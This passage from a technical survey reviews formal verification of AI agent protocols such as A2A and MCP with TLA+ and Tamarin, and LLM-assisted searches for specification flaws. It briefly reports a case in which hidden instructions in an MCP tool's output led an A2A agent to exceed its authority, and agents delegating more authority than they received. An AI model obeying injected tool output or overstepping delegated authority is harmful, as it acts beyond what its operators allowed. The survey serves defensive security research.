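The other eight flaws rest on weaker evidence. Language models converted the specification into a diagram of 37 states and 76 transitions and searched it for flaws, and three of the researchers then reviewed the results. They confirmed 11 of 15 distinct candidates, a precision of 73.3%. Their combined score for precision and completeness, 84.6%, holds only if the search missed no flaws, which nobody has established. The diagram was still useful, because when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, it proposed nine attacks and none survived review. The existing rules already prevented most of them.

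Zheng and colleagues used TLA+ to check A2A, MCP and three other agent protocols, and found 35 weaknesses in the specifications. Tests on real software reproduced at least 12 of them. A2A passed the checks on message format, sessions and identity, but an agent could delegate more authority than it had received. A2A also passed the check on whether agents can prove their capabilities, although Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A agents cannot prove their skills. The two groups may have defined the property differently or examined different versions, so operators need to know the exact wording of a property before they rely on a "pass".

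Zheng and colleagues found more failures when they combined protocols. Across eight combinations, 30 of 43 security requirements failed. In one failure, hidden instructions in an MCP tool's output led an A2A agent to exceed its authority. The example fleet would have this combination if its planner read bug reports through MCP and sent tasks through A2A, so testers should also follow a bug report to the deployment service. The searches stopped after 12 operations, so they could have missed a longer attack, and Zheng and colleagues say their results are not proofs for systems of unlimited size.

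Jiang and colleagues' study of payment protocols does not have that limit, because Tamarin can handle any number of simultaneous sessions. Of their 86 cases, 46 reproduced known or calibration results and 40 were new findings. For each new finding, they proved in the model that a repair works. They confirmed ten representative findings outside the Tamarin models, some in working software and others only in data formats or simulated runs, so the practical importance of the rest is less certain.

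Workload identity has received less attention of this kind. *ABC* (2019) reports a threat-modelling exercise in which SPIFFE's developers listed ways to attack SPIRE, including misrepresenting and stealing an identity. Such a list helps testers choose cases, but there seems to be no published proof of SPIRE's whole process for issuing identities. The newer standards for agents are harder to analyse because they are unfinished. *AIP* (2026) notes that the authorization section of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues still read "TODO Security" in early 2026.

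Few people know how to use Tamarin, which limits its use on real protocols. *MASTA* (2026) introduces a group of language-model agents that write Tamarin models from a prose description and correct them when Tamarin reports a problem. This could make a proof practical for a protocol as small as the example fleet's signed task. But Tamarin cannot check whether the model matches the fleet, so someone who knows the fleet would still have to compare them. If the operators can do only one kind of check, they should choose the acceptance test, because most of the failures in this fleet would come from a forgotten route, a loose rule or a missed update.
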